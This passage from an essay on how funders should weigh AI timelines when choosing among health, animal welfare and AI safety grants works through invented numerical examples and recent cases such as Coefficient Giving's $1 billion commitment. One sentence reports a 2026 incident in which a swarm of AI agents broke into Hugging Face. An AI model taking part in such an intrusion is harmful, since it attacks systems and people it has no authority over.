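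The foundation gave a 25% chance to a median of two years, 50% to five years and 25% to 24 years. On those forecasts, it can expect 7.5 of the 20 programme-years to come before the transition and 12.5 after it. The law is therefore worth

V = 0.5 × 7.5 + p × 1.5 × 0.5 × 12.5 = 3.75 + 9.375p

This comes to 5.6 units if p is 0.2 and 13.1 units if the law is certain to carry over (p = 1). The slow programme is worth 7.5 units if none of its later benefit remains (f = 0), so the law matches it when p is 0.4. The law matches the fast programme when p is 0.13.

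But the threshold of 0.4 assumes that the slow programme loses all its later benefit at the transition. If a fifth of that benefit remained, the programme would be worth 10 units, and p would have to be 0.67 for the law to match it. If more than 45% remained, the law would be worth less even if it were certain to carry over. A campaigner is using two different forecasts of the same transition if they expect the cage law to survive because institutions are durable, but deworming to become worthless because everything will change.

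The earlier rough estimates of f were 0.09 for a cage-free pledge, 0.18 for a pledge that campaigners turn into law, and 0.54 for an AI liability statute. With those values, a rule of the size assumed here would be worth 4.3, 4.9 and 7.1 units respectively. The cage-free law is therefore almost level with the malaria drugs, which are worth 5 units, and the difference is too small to justify choosing one over the other when the inputs are invented.

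Real deworming is also worth less than the slow programme in the example, because the extra earnings start about ten years after treatment. With that delay and an f of 0, it is worth 3.6 units. It is worth more than the fast programme once f is above about 0.09.

All of this assumes that the foundation has decided how many hens kept out of cages are worth one child's life. That judgement could easily matter more than anything it believes about AI.

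### When AI work outweighs a project it leaves intact

The comparison so far has covered only undercutting, which is also the focus of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, an essay by a team at Rethink Priorities. The essay concludes that AI is a poor reason to write off whole causes. One commenter agreed that plenty of other work is about as valuable as ever, but thought this beside the point because the main argument for switching to AI is that AI matters more. A project can keep all its value and still be worth less than work on AI.

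Bednets can be a worse use of money than AI safety work even if AI does not reduce their value. Another commenter pointed out that nets last only about three years, so a transition in 2032 would not affect the benefit of a net that a family hangs this winter. But on the earlier figures for a donor who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, $10,000 of safety work is worth eight lives among people now living, about three times the 2.5 lives that the same money would save if spent on nets.

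Hayley Clatterbuck, who replied for the team, said the team had chosen the narrower question because comparing whole causes was too big a job for one essay. Clatterbuck doubted that AI work always comes out best, and said the essay had left out what other people are already funding and what each person is unusually good at.

A project can still be better than the alternatives after AI has reduced its value. If a health programme was ten times as good as the best available AI grant and AI removes 80% of the programme's value, it is still twice as good as the grant.

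A milder version of the undercutting argument is that AI reduces the value of other causes by 50–90%. Clatterbuck accepts that AI can greatly reduce a project's value but rejects any single percentage, because AI makes some projects more valuable. For example, making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons achieves little when few people know how to use them. If AI supplies the knowledge, the ingredients become the main obstacle.

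How a funder groups its budgets can also distort the choice. If a fixed budget covers AI, pandemics and nuclear war, every extra dollar for AI comes from the other two, even though AI may have made both more dangerous. A commenter on the essay thought that funding for those other risks had already fallen sharply, while funding for poverty and animals had held steady. A funder would do better to take the money from whichever projects AI has undercut most.

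### Why the best cause need not get everything

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* calls AI "the key thing to focus on today". A funder that agrees might still give only part of its money to AI, because the best opportunities in a field run out as the field receives more money.

Suppose the value of the next dollar in each field halves whenever total spending there doubles, and that at equal spending the next dollar does three times as much good in AI safety as in global health. A foundation with $100 million and no other donors to consider should then put $75 million into AI safety and $25 million into health. If AI also halved the value of health work, the best split would be about $86 million and $14 million. Under the original assumptions, if other donors had already spent $300 million on AI safety and nothing on health, the whole $100 million should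 go to health.

Someone giving $10,000 can't use this argument to justify splitting the gift, because that is too little to exhaust the best opportunities in either field. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should give the whole sum wherever the next dollar helps most.

The funder also has to ask whether grants will achieve anything. Bednets have a measured effect, but an AI grant may do nothing or speed up dangerous work. The best evidence for AI grants is that they have created expertise that companies turn out to need. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that one of them, Redwood Research, had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Alexander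 Berger, the foundation's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of organisation clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. This is good evidence that grants can build useful organisations, but not that they have made a catastrophe less likely.

Comparative advantage matters more for work than for money. ScienceMon, the pseudonymous biologist who wanted to give quickly, develops treatments for lung disease and claims no skill in AI safety. Suppose an average hour of AI safety research does three times as much good as an average hour of lung research. A biologist who is five times as productive as average in lung research, but only average in AI safety, does more good by staying in lung research. The same biologist's donations don't depend on those skills and could go to AI safety immediately.

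People can easily use this argument to avoid changing anything. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* doubts that many advocates who accept short timelines are best placed for slow work. Few people in the movement both understand the case for short timelines and are willing to act on it, so being one of them is an advantage.

#### Spreading money across moral views

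A funder may also divide money because it is unsure what matters. In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The model estimates what each recipient achieves in six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead, under eight attitudes to risk. It scores the results under 14 worldviews, each a set of views on matters such as how much animals and later generations count. It then combines each worldview's recommendations in nine ways and averages the results. The fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*.

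One commenter was sceptical about giving 46% to animal welfare when AI might soon make current charities irrelevant. Rethink Priorities replied that the model already reduces the cost-effectiveness of all non-AI work by 40%. Increasing that reduction to 90% barely changes the share for animals and gives AI only slightly more. Catastrophic risks as a group would probably get less, because the reduction also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear war.

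The mix of worldviews used to divide the money explains this surprising result. Five of the 14 give no weight to anything more than a century away, and some of the others are averse to funding projects with a low chance of success. Making bednets less effective doesn't reduce that aversion. The cut also doesn't change how animal and health charities compare with each other.

For someone torn between moral views, those views can matter more than the AI discount. But for a funder with one settled view, a 90% cut could change the whole allocation. The 40% figure came from the modeller's own judgement and informal conversations with several people, some of them at AI companies. It applies equally to every non-AI fund, so it probably discounts malaria drugs that work this season too much and projects whose benefits arrive in twenty years too little. Rethink Priorities says it would like to account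 for timing in later versions.

### The wish to make a difference

Some funders would choose the malaria drugs even if the cage law were worth more on average, because the drugs will almost certainly help someone. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference-making risk aversion. People with this aversion accept a smaller average benefit to reduce the chance that their own contribution achieves nothing.

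Greaves and colleagues describe a donor with $1,000 who thinks a bednet charity is slightly better than a deworming charity, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Giving everything to bednets leaves a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Many people would split the money, which reduces that chance to perhaps 25%. But splitting also lowers the expected amount of good, and the only risk it reduces is that the donor's own giving achieves nothing.

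The problem is clearer with two donors, each choosing between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. Four people therefore live whether both donors choose risky projects or both choose safe ones, but the safe projects do harm twice. Each donor picks the safe project to avoid the chance of saving nobody, and together they produce the worse result.

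Work on AI safety is similar in that thousands of donors each have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a few might succeed where the rest fail. It differs in that there is no guarantee any of them will. Someone who worries about the state of the world, rather than their own impact, might well give more to preventing catastrophe, though Greaves and colleagues say this worry can also lead people to give less.

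They argue that difference-making risk aversion isn't benevolence, but they don't call it wrong, and they consider whether the wish for a meaningful life could justify it. A foundation may also have practical reasons to prefer reliable programmes. It finds out within a year whether the malaria drugs reached the children, and can correct its mistakes. The foundation should add these benefits to its estimate for the drugs. It may also distrust the 40% estimate of the cage law's chances, in which case it should lower that estimate.

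A funder's attitude to risk doesn't always change which cause ranks highest. In Rethink Priorities' *The risks and rewards of prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, wanting to be sure of making a difference favours helping people over helping shrimp, which may not be able to suffer. But helping chickens ranks above both, whether the funder wants to be sure of making a difference, avoid the worst outcomes or achieve the highest average benefit.

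### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's decision in July 2026 to commit $1 billion to GiveWell's programmes is the clearest case of a large funder weighing these considerations together. The commitment nearly doubles the total it had given them over the previous decade. One grant pays to give infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic twice a year. Mass treatment with this antibiotic reduced child deaths by about 14% in a large trial.

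Coefficient Giving halved its minimum standard for health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, returning it to its 2022–23 level. The new minimum is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell had lowered its own minimum from 8 to 6 earlier in the year. A dollar granted at GiveWell's minimum therefore does about a third more good than one granted at Coefficient Giving's, so Coefficient Giving can do more good by moving money to GiveWell until the two minimums are equal. GiveWell can also take large sums without the good done per dollar falling quickly, because delivering drugs and vaccines is easier to expand than research or advocacy.

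The foundation's main reason was that it expected much more money for such work, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, which supplies most of its funds. If next year's donors will pay for the best remaining opportunities anyway, it makes sense to fill today's funding gaps first. Its secondary reason was that AI might reduce the need for this kind of charity.

An invented example shows how the two reasons combine. A foundation has $1 billion for global health, which it can divide between spending now and spending in five years. In each period, the value of the next dollar halves when total spending in that period doubles. The table gives the best amount to spend now.

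| | No other donors later | Others add $500 million later |
|---|---|---|
| Need certain to remain | $500 million | $750 million |
| 50% chance that AI ends the need | $667 million | $1 billion |

Either reason alone justifies spending some of the money sooner, and together they justify spending all of it now. A shorter timeline makes it less likely that the need will remain in five years, which lowers the expected value of later grants and raises spending on children who are ill today. Someone can therefore consistently think that AI will probably make global health charity unnecessary and that such charity should get more money this year.

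The example takes the $1 billion for health as given. A funder who thinks AI work outweighs health work has reason both to shrink that budget and to spend it sooner. Coefficient Giving is also rapidly expanding its work on AI. The people behind the decision could agree on it despite their different timelines, because the case rested mostly on the expected money.

That money is uncertain. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the transcript of a public discussion in July 2026, Berger says the AI boom could create roughly $400 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10% of that a year would provide $40 billion annually. The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich replies that the wealthy have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year, which would provide $4–6 billion. Much of the wealth is in shares of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Berger warns that the estimate depends on the two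 companies' eventual value.

In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the forecast multiplies three uncertain numbers: the value of these assets, the share that goes to charity soon, and the share of that which goes to health and wellbeing. The foundation thinks the total is as likely to far exceed the forecast as to be low or zero, and it would rather act now and correct course later.

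Reich is a critic of large foundations but reaches a similar conclusion about timing. He argues that people who expect abundance within ten or twenty years should give quickly, because fewer causes will need their money afterwards. He particularly objects to donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax deduction at once but set no deadline for passing the money to charities.

The strongest reason to disagree is that AI might increase later need. One reply to ScienceMon described billions of people out of work without savings, while anyone who had invested grew rich. In the example above, with no other donors, doubling the later need would reduce the best amount to spend now from $500 million to $333 million. Another reply was that money may be useless after the transition, so saving it for then would be a mistake. Coefficient Giving's position makes sense if its worries about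 job losses in poor countries are less likely to come true than its hopes of shared wealth. Its $10–30 million call for proposals is partly an attempt to find out which is more likely.

### How animal advocates have responded

Animal advocates have less money and face a wider range of possible futures. In 2025 and 2026, they mostly debated three responses: winning what they can quickly, influencing how AI treats animals, and keeping people and money ready for later.

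The Shrimp Welfare Project is an example of a quick win. It helps shrimp farmers adopt more humane slaughter methods, which can benefit animals almost at once. Many campaigns to change company policy take three to five years, so choosing quick wins would be a change from current practice. On the foundation's three forecasts, a reform that takes four years has a 57% chance of arriving before the transition, and one that takes ten years has a 32% chance.

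In 2026, an advocate who examined the case for quick wins guessed that the expected arrival of transformative AI raises their value relative to medium-term work by a factor of only three or four. The foundation's forecasts support this guess. If nothing survives the transition, a benefit due in ten years loses about two-thirds of its value and one due in fifteen years about three-quarters, so the relative value of immediate benefits rises by factors of 3.1 and 4.4. A ten-year project that was ten times as good as a quick one before accounting for AI would still be about three times as good.

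The factor depends on using a mix of forecasts. Someone certain of a five-year median would get a factor of 8 for a benefit due in fifteen years and 16 for one due in twenty. But this doesn't undermine the advocate's broader point that many people who move to quick wins may do so less because of the arithmetic than because they dislike backing something with a 5% chance of success.

Influencing AI could achieve far more, but it could also do harm. Advocates have befriended researchers at AI companies, written training material and designed tests of how models treat animals. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* warns that they might alienate those researchers, or produce models so insistent about animals that the public turns against the idea. It also suggests laws against factory farms on other planets. Livestock farming in space was already being taught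 in 2022, in a North Carolina school programme called "Nuggets in Mars". Work of this kind is worth much more than quick wins if its effects are good and lasting, and a funder should be able to explain why it expects both.

The third response is to build up savings, skills and contacts until the situation becomes clearer. This suits a funder who expects to learn something useful before the transition, but the money helps no animals until somebody spends it, and the chance to use it well may pass. A small grant can also keep a young field, such as research on wild animal welfare, from disappearing. A funder who treats this as a separate benefit would count it twice if the estimate of the field's later value already includes it.

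The essay's author has moved from animal work towards AI safety and AI welfare, and is least optimistic about quick wins because ending factory farming before the transition could matter far more in the long run. But the author thinks quick wins are the most reasonable choice for someone who expects AI soon and doubts that anyone can predict what follows. The disagreement is again about f. An advocate who puts f near zero should help shrimp this year, while one who can explain how a reform would last should work on that reform. The hardest projects to defend are those that take ten years to help any animal and come with no such explanation.

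### Checks before committing the money

Before signing anything, the foundation can halve and double its timelines. In the table, all three medians change together, so two, five and 24 years become one, 2.5 and 12 when halved, and four, ten and 48 when doubled.

| Timelines | Fast | Slow, f = 0 | Slow, f = 0.2 | Law, p = 0.2 | Law, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 5 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
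| As estimated | 5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Doubled | 5 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

If none of the slow programme's later benefit survives the transition, halving the timelines is just enough to change the choice between the fast and slow programmes. If a fifth of that benefit survives, the slow programme comes first in every row. The foundation would therefore learn more by finding out what happens to dewormed children's earnings in an automated economy than by buying another forecast of AGI.

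The two mistakes also differ in size. With an f of 0, the slow programme yields 0.3 units less than the fast one if the timelines turn out to be half as long, while the fast programme yields 5.8 units less than the slow one if they turn out to be twice as long. A foundation that is unsure of its forecast therefore has some reason to choose the slow programme, although the ten-year delay before real deworming pays off would narrow the gap between the two losses.

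**Who a mistake harms** matters as well as how large it is. If Coefficient Giving's expected donors never appear, the foundation will have spent its money on good programmes a few years early, but clinics that hired nurses during a one-off surge in funding may have to dismiss them, and children who fall ill in 2029 may find no one to treat them. If a regulator moves investigators from hiring software to new AI models and the forecast is wrong, the harm falls on job applicants, who had no say in the decision. A funder can reduce such harm by telling charities how long the money will last, paying for a gradual wind-down, and keeping a reserve for programmes that other donors were supposed to take over.

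The last check is to decide in advance what would reopen the decision. A new AI model or one forecaster's change of mind is a poor trigger, since forecasts have recently moved in both directions. Better triggers are events that would change the ranking:

- the foundation's own forecasts shorten by nearly half, which is where the fast programme overtakes the slow one if f is 0;
- donations from AI wealth fall well below what the foundation expected by a date it has written down;
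- a court or legislature decides whether the cage law applies to farms that AI runs, which would change p;
- a cheap new drug or a collapse in export jobs reaches the countries where the programmes work.

For each of these, the foundation should also write down what it would do and how much notice it would give the people who depend on its grants.
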